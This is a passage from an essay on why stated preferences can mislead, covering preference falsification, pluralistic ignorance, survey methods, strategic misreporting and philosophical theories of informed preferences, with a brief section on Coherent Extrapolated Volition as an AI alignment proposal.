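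The economists Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman (not the philosopher Daniel Hausman) replied that people who name a sum for a good cause are mostly expressing approval of it, so their answers aren't preferences over the thing in question. They pointed out that people say they would pay about the same for very different amounts of protection, as in the study of birds and oil ponds. If Diamond and Hausman are right, halving the stated sums can't help, because the results still wouldn't depend on the number of birds.

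Defenders of the method, notably Richard Carson and Theodore Groves, answered that critics were lumping together two kinds of survey. In the first, respondents think their answers can't affect anything, so they have no reason to answer carefully, and nobody should expect much from the results. In the second, which researchers call consequential, respondents think their answers might affect a policy they care about, so they have a reason to consider what they would be giving up.

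There is some support for this. In Atozou and colleagues' data, the median ratio was 1.08 where researchers had used a technique to reduce the bias and 1.58 where they hadn't. But that comparison covers several techniques, such as warning people beforehand that respondents tend to overstate, or asking how sure they are and treating an unsure yes as a no. The second technique lowers the total even if nobody answers more honestly. In a 2018 review of 132 studies, Jerrod Penn and Wuyang Hu looked at consequentiality separately and also found that it was associated with less bias.

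That is a decent answer to the complaint that people overstate what they would pay, but a weaker one to Diamond and Hausman, because a group could name realistic sums on average and still name the same sum for 2,000 birds as for 200,000.

### When honesty is socially costly

A resident whose employer is building the bridge has a reason to say yes even if she doesn't want it. Preference falsification means expressing a preference one does not hold because of perceived social pressure. Survey researchers also use a wider term, social desirability bias, for any tendency to answer as one thinks one ought to. In *The Social Desirability Atlas*, Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025) trace this bias to respondents' worries that a truthful answer will bring punishment, draw disapproval from others, or damage their self-image.

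Researchers can check what people say about their behaviour against records, which they can't do for preferences. People who have done something disreputable often deny it, while people who haven't done it rarely claim to have. In a study of Ugandan businesses, 85 per cent of those that had evaded tax denied it when interviewers asked directly.

People can answer differently when another person asks the question. During Norway's 2019 local elections, researchers randomly assigned people to a telephone interview or a web questionnaire. Overreporting of voting was 4.2 per cent by phone and 2.8 per cent online, while underreporting was 0.3 per cent in both. The effect is small, but voting in a local election is not a very sensitive subject, and a stranger on the phone exerts little social pressure.

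An experiment on immigration found that people were less willing to support an anti-immigration group when they thought their choice might not stay private. Before the 2016 American presidential election, Leonardo Bursztyn, Georgy Egorov and Stefano Fiorin asked people in strongly Republican states whether they would authorise a donation to such a group. When promised anonymity, 54 per cent authorised it, compared with 34 per cent when participants thought a researcher might contact them about their answers. Among people first told that Donald Trump was certain to win their state, the difference disappeared because more people authorised the donation without anonymity, while the proportion who did so anonymously stayed about the same.

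### How one person can change nearly everyone's answer

The economist Timur Kuran, who coined the term preference falsification, wanted to explain why revolutions surprise people. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fled, the CIA judged his position very secure. Kuran (1989) proposed in *Sparks and prairie fires* that people who dislike a government hide their dislike as long as the opposition looks weak, so nobody, including the other people hiding it, can see how weak the government is.

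In his model a person deciding what to say in public has three things to consider, which Ross and Wang (2025), in *Modelling conditionally respected social norms*, set out as intrinsic, reputational and expressive utility. Intrinsic utility is what she gets from the outcome itself. Reputational utility is what other people's reactions are worth to her, and expressive utility is the value she places on saying what she thinks. The outcome then drops out of her decision, because one voice among millions can't change it. (That is a good approximation for a country and a poor one for a committee of five.)

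What remains is a trade-off between reputation and self-expression, and reputation depends on how many people are already on each side. A simple version shows how this produces a tipping point. Let *x* be 0 for someone who privately supports the government completely and 1 for someone who opposes it completely. Let *S* be the share of people who oppose it in public, *a* the weight she gives to reputation and *b* the weight she gives to self-expression. Siding with the government is worth *a*(1 − *S*) + *b*(1 − *x*) to her, and siding with the opposition is worth *aS* + *bx*. She switches to the opposition once *S* exceeds

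½ + (*b*/2*a*)(1 − 2*x*).

Someone who completely opposes the government, and gives self-expression three-fifths as much weight as reputation, has a threshold of one-fifth. She keeps quiet until a fifth of the population has spoken out.

Kuran's *Now Out of Never* (1991), an article on the collapse of communism in Eastern Europe, applies the idea to ten people. Their thresholds, as percentages of the group, are

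0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100.

The person with a threshold of 0 opposes the government whatever anyone else does, so public opposition is 10 per cent. The other nine people would join only if opposition were at least 20 per cent, so they support the government in public.

Now suppose the second person has a bad encounter with an official, and her threshold falls from 20 to 10. She joins the opposition, bringing it to 20 per cent. That is enough for the third person to join, which is enough for the fourth, and so on up to the ninth. The opposition now has nine people out of ten, although only one person's feelings changed.

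If the third person's threshold had been 30 instead of 20, opposition would have grown to two people after the same bad encounter and then stopped. Before the encounter, both groups would have shown nine supporters and one opponent, so an observer couldn't have told them apart.

The new majority may be no more sincere than the old one. In the simple version above, reputational pressure is equally strong on both sides, so anyone with a threshold over 50 per cent privately leans towards the government. Of the ten people, five lean against it, four lean towards it, and one is torn. In public they go from nine-to-one support for the government to nine-to-one opposition, and the public count never resembles the private one. If the government can punish people more severely than the opposition can, some of those with high thresholds may privately oppose it after all, but we can't tell that from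 their thresholds alone.

Sudden reversals like those of 1979 and 1989 fit the model but don't prove it, since people sometimes change their minds quickly. Kuran also argues that people who falsify their preferences sometimes come to hold the ones they express, which ends the discomfort of pretending. A consensus that began as a pretence can therefore become sincere.

### When everyone misjudges everyone else

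Pluralistic ignorance occurs when people are mistaken about what others in their group think or do. Typically, the members of a majority each believe they are in the minority. Pluralistic ignorance often accompanies preference falsification, but Ross and Wang argue for keeping the two apart because the first is about what people believe and the second is about what they express. For example, people in a police state may all praise the regime even though they know that everyone else hates it too.

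In a field study in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott privately asked young married men whether women should be allowed to work outside the home. Eighty-seven per cent said yes, but about three-quarters of the men underestimated how many of the others had said so. The researchers then told a random half the true figure, which made them more likely to sign their wives up for a job-matching service (32 per cent did, compared with 23 per cent of the rest).

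In the Abilene paradox, a group adopts a plan that none of its members wants, because each believes that the others want it. The name comes from a story that the management scholar Jerry Harvey told in 1974, in which four members of a Texas family drove 53 miles to Abilene for a bad meal. Afterward, each admitted to having agreed only to please the others, though nobody had threatened them. In the same way, a town meeting could vote unanimously for a bridge that nobody there wants.

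Researchers who study preference falsification outside the laboratory rarely know what people privately prefer. In *Social Conformity Under Evolving Private Preferences*, Duffy and Lafky (2021) avoided this problem by assigning preferences to the players in an experiment. In every round, each player chose X or Y. Players earned more when more of the others made the same choice, and they earned an additional amount if their choice matched their assigned preference. All the players initially preferred X, and then their assigned preferences changed to Y one player at a time.

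Groups kept choosing X after most of their members had come to prefer Y. When the rewards for conformity were low, the change to Y began early but took a long time, and players lost rewards while they disagreed. Higher rewards delayed the change but made it faster once it began. In a few groups with high rewards, players were still choosing X when every one of them preferred Y. Unanimity is therefore weakest as evidence of what people prefer in groups where they lose the most by dissenting, and those groups are also the most likely to be unanimous.

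### Asking without finding out who said what

Respondents can avoid disapproval if nobody can connect them with their answers. A list experiment tries to make this possible in a survey. The researcher randomly divides people into two groups and gives one group a list of harmless statements, such as liking coffee, owning a pet and having travelled abroad. The other group gets the same list plus a sensitive statement, such as having used illegal drugs. People report only how many statements are true of them. If the averages are 1.8 for the first group and 2.3 for the second, the difference of 0.5 implies that half the people in the second group have used drugs, but the researcher can't tell which people have.

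The council could run a list experiment by adding "I want the bridge" to a list of statements about swimming pools and bus routes, but it would need a lot of residents for a precise estimate. If the number of true statements typically varies by about one from person to person, a list experiment with 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, compared with about 3 points for a direct question.

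The method also fails to protect a resident who agrees with every statement on the longer list, because anyone who sees her total can tell that she agrees with the sensitive one. It doesn't help someone who would rather not admit the truth to herself. Its unusual procedure and conspicuous secrecy may also alert people that the subject is dangerous.

List experiments usually find more of whatever people are thought to hide, which could mean that the method works, as researchers have often concluded, or that confused respondents miscounted. Telling these apart requires accurate information about each respondent, and Bursztyn and colleagues know of only two studies that compared list experiments with such information. In the study of Ugandan businesses, about 18 per cent of the reports of tax evasion were false with the list, compared with 5 per cent with a direct question. In the other study,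 on voter turnout, the list was also less accurate than a direct question, apparently because some people gave a plausible number without going through the statements.

These are only two studies, and both asked about past behaviour, which may be harder to admit than an opinion. Still, they remove the main argument for preferring the list's answer whenever the two methods disagree. In *Measuring social norms*, Reitmann, Mahé and colleagues (2026) asked young people in Tunisia about women working outside the home, some directly and some through a list. The results differed significantly, especially among men. Either the men had adjusted their direct answers or they had mishandled the list. The estimated prevalence of pluralistic ignorance varied widely depending on the method.

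A secret ballot is simpler than either, and Kuran defines a private preference as the position a person would take in one. Where a ballot is impractical, it may be enough to know how much people distort their answers. Braghieri uses a model in *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission* to show that distorted answers can still be fully informative. If every resident exaggerates her enthusiasm by one point on a ten-point scale, a reader can subtract the point. But if some residents care a great deal about their image and others don't, no correction can distinguish an honest enthusiast's 7 from that of a lukewarm resident who wants to please.

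### False answers that pay

Even without social pressure, people can have a strategic reason to misreport when their answers are private and have real consequences. Suppose the council asks each household the most it would pay for the bridge, and will build it, at a tax of $400 per household, if the average answer exceeds $400. A household that values the bridge at $450 does best to write $10,000 to raise the average, while one that values it at $350 does best to write zero to lower it.

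For things that people can buy individually, economists have procedures in which people do best by answering honestly. In one that Schmidt and Bijmolt describe, a person names the most she would pay for a product, and the researcher then draws a price at random. She has to buy at that price if it is no higher than her figure, and can't buy otherwise. Her figure never affects the price, so she gains nothing by misstating it. If she values the product at $40 but says $50, she might have to buy it for $45, and if she says $30, she might miss the chance to buy it for $35.

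Ordinary market research lacks this protection. Consumers who suspect that their answers will affect future prices have a reason to understate what they would pay. Schmidt and Bijmolt nevertheless found that people overstated it on average, and that they did so less when researchers asked for a figure directly than when they inferred one from choices among products. They take this as a point in favour of direct questions. But the same result would appear if some people gave low figures to keep prices down, since their understatement would offset part of the hypothetical bias and make the average look more accurate than the individual answers were.

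A town can't buy a bridge at a random price, but Carson and Groves point out that a yes-or-no question can give residents a similar reason to answer truthfully if a compulsory tax would pay for the bridge. If the tax is $400, a resident who values the bridge at $450 wants it built, and saying yes can only make that more likely. A resident who values it at $350 has the same reason to say no. If voluntary donations paid for the bridge instead, both residents might say yes to get the project started and then give nothing.

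The incentive to be honest also weakens when there is a third option. A resident who would most like a ferry may say yes to the bridge because she thinks the ferry has no chance and fears getting nothing. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved that under any voting rule where at least three options can win and no single person dictates the result, somebody can sometimes do better by misreporting her ranking.

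Telling residents that their answers will decide the matter makes them take the question seriously, but it also gives them a reason to answer tactically. A council would do best to ask about one specific bridge with one specific tax, though it would then learn little about what residents think of the ferry.

### A product people use and wish did not exist

The council might avoid these problems by watching what people do instead of relying on what they say. Real choices have consequences, unlike answers to hypothetical questions, and people make many of them in private. Social media is a good test of this approach because billions of people choose to use it.

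*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students that used offers of real money to measure how much they valued TikTok and Instagram. On average, TikTok users wanted $55 to give up their accounts for four weeks while their fellow students kept using the app. The usual inference from such choices is that TikTok was making them better off.

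The researchers also asked students how much they would value a four-week shutdown of the platforms for all participants at the university, themselves included. TikTok users were now willing to pay an average of $24 for the shutdown, and 60 per cent of them put a negative value on the platform. Instagram users wanted $47 to leave by themselves but would have paid $6 for everyone to leave. Students who didn't use the platforms would on average have paid more than users to be rid of them.

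The two sets of answers are consistent. A student deciding whether to keep her account compares being on TikTok with being off it while everyone else is on it, and she cannot choose whether TikTok exists. When the researchers asked users who wished the platforms gone why they stayed, the most common reason was fear of missing out. It was the main motive for 76 per cent of these users on Instagram and 40 per cent on TikTok. Each new user makes staying away a little worse for everyone else, so a platform can grow while many of the people on it come to wish it had never started. Only 5 per cent of respondents said they would prefer a world without a maps app, which has no such social side.

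The participants were students, and the shutdown would have lasted four weeks. The experiment also doesn't show that stated preferences are the better guide. When the researchers asked directly, 33 per cent of TikTok users said they would prefer to live in a world without the app, but 60 per cent put a negative value on it when money was involved. For Instagram, 57 per cent said they would prefer a world without it and 46 per cent put a negative value on it. The questions may have measured different preferences, because one was about a world without the app and the other was about a month without it on one campus.

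The experiment shows that a sincere, private choice with money at stake can mislead an observer about what people want for the group. Traffic on the finished bridge could mislead the council in the same way. If the ferry closed and the shops moved to the far bank, nearly everyone might cross every day, including residents who would have paid to keep the town as it was.

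## What people would want if they were better informed

Suppose all ninety residents prefer the bridge and say so honestly, but believe the tax is $40 a year when it is $400. Their answers show only that they want the bridge at $40 a year. The council might reply that most of them would still say yes if they knew the real price, but that is a claim about their informed preferences, which the survey did not measure.

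An informed preference is what a person would prefer with full relevant information and sound reasoning. Someone can have one without knowing it, even if they never get that information. A reflective preference, by contrast, is one that a person still holds after actually reconsidering it.

Philosophers developed the idea of informed preferences mainly to explain what is good for a person, but it is also an account of what a person really wants. The two can differ, as with the resident who wants the bridge only because of the clinic.

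### Four definitions

In *The Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick considered defining a person's good as what he would now want overall if he accurately foresaw the results of everything he could do and adequately imagined what they would be like. Foresight alone is not enough, because a resident can know that a new bridge means eight months of pile-driving without having imagined what that would be like. Sidgwick found the definition intelligible, but preferred to say that reason itself directs people towards their good.

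In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed a procedure for testing what a person would want if she were better informed, which he called cognitive psychotherapy. The person calls the relevant facts to mind repeatedly, vividly and at the times when they bear on the desire, while nobody praises, scolds or bribes her. A desire is rational in Brandt's sense if it would survive this process. Suppose a resident wants a bridge mainly because her father used to sneer at towns without one. Her desire is irrational in this sense if it would fade once she had reminded herself often enough of where it came from.

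Brandt counted only the facts available in a person's day, roughly its science plus other public evidence. *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of the debate by the essayist gwern, reports Don Loeb's objection that this implausibly makes a person's good depend on what scientists happen to know. A smoker in 1900 could not have learned that cigarettes cause lung cancer, so her desire to smoke might have passed Brandt's test even though cigarettes were just as bad for her.

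The economist John Harsanyi distinguished a person's manifest preferences from her true preferences. The former are those her behaviour shows, including any based on mistakes. The latter are those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind best suited to rational choice. As Fumagalli notes, Harsanyi also wanted to exclude antisocial preferences such as sadism and envy. Better information can't replace this moral restriction, because a man who wants the bridge in order to ruin the ferry owner might still want it however much he learned.

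Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, instead asks what a person's fully informed self would want the actual person to want if he were in that person's place. This informed self has unlimited powers of thought and imagination and complete knowledge of himself and his circumstances. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. The fully informed Lonnie knows this and knows how little Lonnie would enjoy clear fluids, but would still want him to want them.

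What an informed person would choose for herself can differ from what she would want her actual, uninformed self to do. Suppose someone sells an honest and thorough report on the bridge for $20. A fully informed resident wouldn't buy it, because she already knows everything in it. If what is good for a resident were whatever her informed self would choose, the report would be worthless to her, and so would every other way of learning anything. But the informed resident could sensibly want her uninformed self to buy the report. Railton likewise points out that a fully informed adviser has no use for more information, but would want it in the other person's position.

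### Wanting to want

Other philosophers think that what a person really wants depends on her attitude to her own desires. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt describes an addict who craves a drug and also wants not to crave it. The second wish is a second-order desire, a desire about one's own desires. Frankfurt thinks the addict can make one side of this conflict more truly his own by wanting it to win. The addict may already know everything about the drug, so more information might not end the conflict.

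People can want to want something without valuing it. Frankfurt also describes a doctor who wants to feel an addict's craving for a drug, because he thinks it would help him understand his patients, but does not want to take the drug. Frankfurt therefore emphasizes a narrower kind of second-order desire, in which a person wants a particular desire to lead them to act.

In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), David Lewis argues that to value something is to want to want it, and that something is a value if people would be disposed to value it once they had imagined it as fully as possible. Frankfurt's addict can consult his second-order desires as they are, but Lewis would have him first imagine what he desires. Lewis's account is also less detached than Railton's, because the person consults her own wishes about what to want instead of judging the wishes of someone who knows less than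 she does.

The philosopher Gary Watson objected to Frankfurt that a second-order desire is just one more desire, so it is unclear why it should represent what the whole person wants. A resident whose parents taught her that wanting convenience is shameful may want not to want the bridge, but on reflection she might drop that second-order desire and still want the bridge. Second-order desires can also depend on information. *On the limits of idealized values* describes a hypothetical person, Betty, who feels passionately about a cause. She would see her passion differently if she learned that it came from a desire to impress. Until then, she has no reason to want to be rid of it, so asking her what she wants to want would not reveal the problem.

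### The argument from mistaken beliefs

The case for preferring informed preferences to stated ones is simple enough to set out in steps:

1. People want things under descriptions.
2. A false belief can make the thing a person asks for differ from the description under which she wants it.
3. So correcting her beliefs brings what she asks for closer to what she wants.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B. Fred wants "the box containing the diamond", so someone who knew where the diamond was would not be helping him by handing him box A.

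The first step works well for diamonds, because any box with the diamond in it will do. It works less well for attachments to particular things, because correcting a belief can remove a want without revealing what the want was for. In another case from *On the limits of idealized values*, Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is really a simple robot with no feelings. If Alfred knew, he would stop caring about it in this way. He wouldn't simply move his affection to the nearest conscious dog, as Fred would happily move to box B, so it is hard to say that he always wanted happiness for a conscious dog.

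The second step is true, but it covers only part of what better information does. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible. Her case is like Fred's. He also considers someone who would love pineapple but has not discovered it. She need not have any false beliefs about pineapple, and may have no misdirected desire for it. Information would give her a new desire. Trying some may well be good for her, but it would be a stretch to say that she wanted pineapple all along.

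The third step doesn't follow if a person has more than one false belief. Suppose a resident would pay $25 a year for every minute off her daily journey. The bridge would save her 20 minutes, worth $500 to her, and would cost her $400, so with full information she would say yes. She believes it will save 40 minutes, worth $1,000 to her, and cost $800, so she says yes anyway. If the council then corrects her about the time but not about the cost, she compares a benefit of $500 with a cost of $800 and says no.

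Correcting one error has moved her away from the answer she would give if she knew everything. A leaflet containing only true statements could do the same to a whole town. This is a good reason to define an informed preference as one based on all the relevant information rather than just more of it, since a person who knows everything relevant has no errors left to distort her answer.

David Enoch asked a more basic question in 2005, quoted in gwern's summary: if a person's wants determine what is good for her, why correct them at all? People check that a watch's battery works because the watch is supposed to track the time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were always whatever the watch showed, nobody would have that reason to check the battery.

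The diamond example suggests that when Fred is mistaken about a fact, we correct his belief to find out what he wants, not to overrule it. This doesn't explain why the person should also be calm or have a better imagination, as Harsanyi and Sidgwick require. Railton can give a fuller answer, because he thinks that clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about him, such as his dehydration and his tastes, and that the same facts explain the adviser's opinion. But then the adviser is rather like the watch, since the adviser's opinion is evidence of what is good for Lonnie and doesn't make it good.

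### Comparing lives nobody has lived

Choosing between a bridge and no bridge takes only a little imagination. But an account of a person's good also has to rank whole lives, and Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that full information makes such an account unworkable. Part of the relevant information is what each life is like, and sometimes a person can learn that only by living it. The philosopher L. A. Paul gives an extreme example in *Becoming a Vampire*. Nobody can know what being a vampire is like before becoming one, so no human can compare that life with her own.

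The informed self might therefore have to live all the lives she is comparing. According to gwern's summary, Sobel considers two ways she could do this. She could live them one after another and remember them all. But she might then arrive in a village with memories of being a surgeon in Paris, so she would never learn what it is like to spend a lifetime there knowing nothing else. Or she could forget each life before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. She would then remember a different verdict from each life, formed by the tastes she had in it, and would still need a way to choose among them.

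Some critics argue that Sobel demands too much accuracy. Stephen Campbell proposed comparing lives in pairs and accepting a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise, as people do when comparing flavours of ice cream. Anton Tupa doubted that knowing what an experience is like matters much for evaluating it. If he is right, a good judge could assess a life without adopting the point of view of the person living it.

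A comment on the essay *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* adds that having lived a life can make someone a worse judge of it. Someone who had become addicted to heroin would think heroin a great idea, but that is hardly a reason to give her heroin now. This seems right, but it creates a problem for the theory. We now need a way to tell whether an experience has informed or corrupted a person's judgment, and full information was supposed to make that unnecessary.

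Connie Rosati (1995) doubted that one personality could compare different lives. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, illustrates the point with ice cream. Someone who chooses peach over licorice keeps the same tastes whichever she eats. But someone deciding whether to become attentive to other people's feelings or stubbornly blind to them is also deciding which tastes and sensibilities to have. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own with which to prefer either.

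Norlin thinks Rosati shows that such an adviser is very hard to imagine, but not that she is impossible. He also notes that the argument doesn't apply to theories that require less knowledge, such as only what the person herself is capable of knowing. The argument matters more for some public decisions than for others. Commuters can appreciate a shorter journey without becoming different people, but people in a fishing village might have to change that much to appreciate a future in which their children grow up as commuters.

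### The same facts, told differently

Even for an ordinary choice, full information may not produce a single answer. David Velleman argued in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988) that the same facts can move people differently depending on how they represent them, and that no single representation is the right one. A resident could learn about the bridge accurately from a table of traffic forecasts, a film about the clinic or a walk along the bank where the approach road would go. Brandt's procedure requires people to represent the facts vividly, but a resident who spent an hour a day vividly picturing every way a bridge can collapse might stop wanting one without learning anything new.

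Tversky and Kahneman's disease experiment shows that people's choices can depend heavily on whether they read about lives saved or about deaths. Giving people both descriptions helps when there are only two, but it doesn't determine how much attention each should get or which should come first.

Railton partly concedes this. He argues that we can often tell how someone's desires would change after a small change in her beliefs, so we should be able to work out the adviser's desires through a long series of small changes. In a footnote he admits that this works only if the order of the changes doesn't affect the result, which he calls "a big 'if'". He also hopes that a person's beliefs, taken together, would largely determine her desires, but he adds that this would hold only "given a choice of language", and Velleman points out that there are many languages to choose from.

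We can keep the theory despite this problem if we accept that it will sometimes give no single answer. Railton allows that an adviser may find several sets of wants equally appealing, in which case several alternatives are equally good for the person. Similarly, if a resident would prefer the bridge after every fair presentation of the facts, we can say that she has an informed preference for it. If her answer would depend on whether she saw the film or the table first, she has no informed preference, and a council that claims to know what she would want if she were better informed is in effect choosing which one she sees first.

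### Whether the informed self is still the same person

Rosati also questioned why anyone should care what her informed self wants. Norlin illustrates this with a woman who freely tells her friends about their faults. Her informed self would need empathy to understand how this makes them feel. But if the woman has no empathy, she may not care what her empathetic informed self wants for her, just as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-lover wants her to. Loeb, whom Fumagalli quotes, similarly worries that a person's fully informed counterpart would be so different from her that it is hard to see why its motives should matter to her good.

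The adviser model was partly meant to deal with this. Lonnie's adviser bases his recommendations on Lonnie's tastes, not his own, so having better taste in drinks doesn't distort his advice. But he still judges by his own priorities, which may have come to differ from Lonnie's. In Sobel's extreme case, an adviser who has experienced perfection might regard the actual person's life as so limited that she would be better off dead.

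The comments on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* suggest that this last verdict would come from mistakenly treating the actual person's life as a loss. People typically feel a loss about twice as strongly as an equal gain, so an adviser who imagined stepping down into that life would see an enormous loss. The actual person wouldn't be giving anything up, and an adviser who accurately understood how she experiences her own life could take that into account.

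*The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, a 1997 thesis by Beaulieu, offers another reply. It argues that a person's ideals about what kind of person to be are already part of what motivates her, so the adviser can appeal to them as well as to her present tastes. For example, a woman who lacks empathy but would like to be a better friend has a reason of her own to listen to the adviser. Rosati's objection still applies to her if she has no such ideal.

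Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, reaches a more restrictive conclusion. The adviser cannot want a person to want something if it would be irrational for her to want it, and whether it is irrational depends on how she could come to want it. So the information the adviser could reliably convey to her limits what the adviser can reasonably recommend. This makes the imaginary adviser much more like a real one, who can inform people only through a leaflet and perhaps an hour at a public meeting.

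Yudkowsky measures the gap between a person and her informed self by how hard it would be to explain the informed self's wishes to her. Fred would accept the point about the diamond at once. He might need years of education to understand other conclusions, and he might never understand some of them. Yudkowsky thinks that people who act on behalf of others should normally act only on wishes that would be easy to explain, because they extrapolate badly and are too fond of interfering for someone's own good. If Fred says he has heard the argument and still disagrees, they should accept his answer. Under this rule, the council could act on what residents would say once they knew the real tax, but not on what it thinks they would say after a degree in transport economics.

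### A less demanding theory

Fumagalli defends informed preferences without requiring full information. He distinguishes ideal preferences, which people would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities, from informed preferences, which they can form from accurate information and considered judgment about their options. His "informed" is a weaker standard than the one for Harsanyi's true preferences. He calls the ideal version untenable and thinks the arguments of Sobel, Rosati and Loeb count against it but not against the informed version. An informed preference can rest on incomplete information and even be partly inconsistent with the person's other preferences.

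Fumagalli first considers whether informed preferences exist. Robert Sugden and his co-authors accuse economists of imagining a rational agent inside each person, with consistent preferences that errors hide. Psychologists have found no such agent. The critics add that if informed preferences are merely hypothetical, it is unclear how they relate to the actual person's welfare. Fumagalli answers that a preference counts as informed because it meets certain conditions, whatever mental process produced it. A preference that a person forms only when she has to choose, for example, can still be consistent and rest on accurate information. He also argues that people who act on informed preferences tend to do better by their own goals, and that people with circular preferences can lose money on every round of a series of trades.

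The next objection is that nobody can reconstruct these preferences, because a person's inconsistent answers fit several different reconstructions. Fumagalli replies that most people are consistent enough for an observer to infer something about their preferences, and that many revise circular choices when someone points them out. An observer who can't infer a single figure may still be able to infer a range. If a resident would pay between $450 and $600 for the bridge depending on how the council asks, her answers still show that she favours it at $400.

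Critics such as Richard Kraut and Daniel Hausman accept all this for the sake of argument but deny that it gives informed preferences any authority. They say that finding out what someone would prefer is different from finding out what is good for her. Fumagalli points out that many cases are not in dispute, and that rival theories of welfare have disputed cases too. Both points are fair, but they show only that the informed-preference theory is no worse off than its rivals. The evidence that informed people better achieve their own goals doesn't show that informed preferences determine what is good for people either, because we would expect the same result if preferences were merely good evidence of welfare.

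Defenders of the weaker theory also have to specify how much information is enough. Fumagalli thinks this can reasonably vary with the person and the choice, which is sensible, but somebody still has to decide. The weaker theory also faces the problem of the resident with two false beliefs, who became better informed when the council corrected her about the time but then gave a worse answer. If a theory requires less information, more real people can meet its standard, but we can be less sure that their remaining mistakes don't matter.

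### Extrapolating everyone's wishes

Yudkowsky proposed relying on humanity's informed consensus instead of its stated one. A powerful AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were and had grown up further together, and would act where these extrapolated wishes strongly agreed. A strong and settled wish of 10 per cent of humanity could counter a weak and muddled one of 60 per cent, and preventing something would take less agreement than bringing it about. His essay already describes itself as obsolete, and the idea never became a working design. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, describes it as far too difficult for a first attempt at advanced AI, and in a note added in 2023 Yudkowsky doubted that humans should try it at all. More recently, Ghafouri and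 colleagues share the aim of looking past people's current choices, but object that the proposal requires solving the whole problem of extrapolation first. They would rather hold AI systems to fixed requirements such as accuracy and honesty. *Positive Alignment* (2026) doesn't assume that human flourishing has a single coherent endpoint to extrapolate to. The AI company Anthropic departs further from the proposal. Its written principles tell its model Claude to follow its best guess about its overseers' current wishes and not "conclusions they haven't yet reached".

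## Whether informed preferences can be worked out from answers and choices

Anyone who wants to act on people's informed preferences has to start from their actual answers and choices, which often conflict. Suppose a cafeteria sells cake and fruit, and Joe takes whichever is at the front of the counter. The manager wants to arrange the counter to suit him best. She knows what he picks under each arrangement, but it's not obvious that she can work out from this which food he would prefer if he were well informed and thinking clearly.

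Joe comes from *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016), which borrows the cafeteria from the lawyer Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler. Sunstein and Thaler argue that whoever arranges the counter can't avoid influencing what people eat, so she should steer customers towards what is best by their own judgment. This means roughly what they would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

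### Counting only choices that never reverse

Bernheim and his fellow economist Antonio Rangel proposed a rule that does not require guessing what Joe is thinking. It ranks one option above another only if a person never chooses the second when the first is available.

Ferreira (2022), in *Which choices merit deference?*, states the rule formally. Let *A* be the set of options on offer. Let *d* be the conditions of the choice, such as the layout of the counter, that may affect what the person does but that the observer considers irrelevant to what is good for him. Let *C*(*A*, *d*) be whatever he is willing to choose in that situation. Then *x* ranks above *y* if and only if

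*y* is not in *C*(*A*, *d*) for any (*A*, *d*) in which *x* and *y* are both available.

Joe has taken fruit when he could have had cake and cake when he could have had fruit, so the rule ranks neither above the other. The rule can still be of some use to the manager. If the counter also holds a stale sandwich that Joe never takes, however she displays it, the rule ranks both cake and fruit above the sandwich.

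Watching Joe for longer won't help, because once the manager has seen him choose between two options, further observations can remove a ranking but never add one. If he took fruit on ninety-nine days and cake on one, the rule would treat him the same as someone who alternated. Bernheim and Rangel tell the planner "to live with whatever ambiguity remains".

The observer also has to decide what belongs in *d*. Infante and colleagues cite the economist Michael Bacharach's argument that Joe may see "the cake at the front" and "the cake at the back" as different options, much as the last apple was a different option for Erna. If he does, his choices are consistent. Calling him inconsistent requires judging that position shouldn't matter. That judgment is easy to accept for cake, but harder for, say, the order in which a council lists two sites for a bridge, if residents take the order as a hint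 about which site the engineers favour.

### Discarding choices made in error

Bernheim and Rangel partly relax their rule by letting the observer discard "suspect" choices, which people make when something impairs their ability to notice or process information, or to carry out their decisions. If a pillar hid the fruit from Joe on the day he took the cake, the manager can discard that choice. Only his choice of fruit over cake remains, so fruit now ranks higher. But if Joe could see both options on both days, the manager can't discard either choice.

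Other economists go further and treat inconsistent choices as mistakes. They try to reconstruct the preferences the person would have acted on without those mistakes, an approach Hausman calls preference purification. For this to work, the observer must be able to recognise a mistake without already knowing what the person prefers. The preferences left after removing the mistakes must also be consistent, or the observer is no better off.

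Sometimes we can work out what people would prefer without relying on their choices, as when the same product is sold at different prices. Some energy companies sell the same product under such complicated tariffs that customers often fail to choose the cheapest. Infante and colleagues accept that these customers are making a mistake, since we can safely assume that they would rather pay less for the same thing.

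Informed preferences are harder to work out when there is no such ranking. In one experiment that Infante and colleagues describe, some students received a coffee mug and said what they would sell it for, while others chose between a mug and various sums of money. The median value was $7.12 for the sellers and $3.12 for the choosers. Already having the mug seems a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly, but we can't tell from the experiment whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

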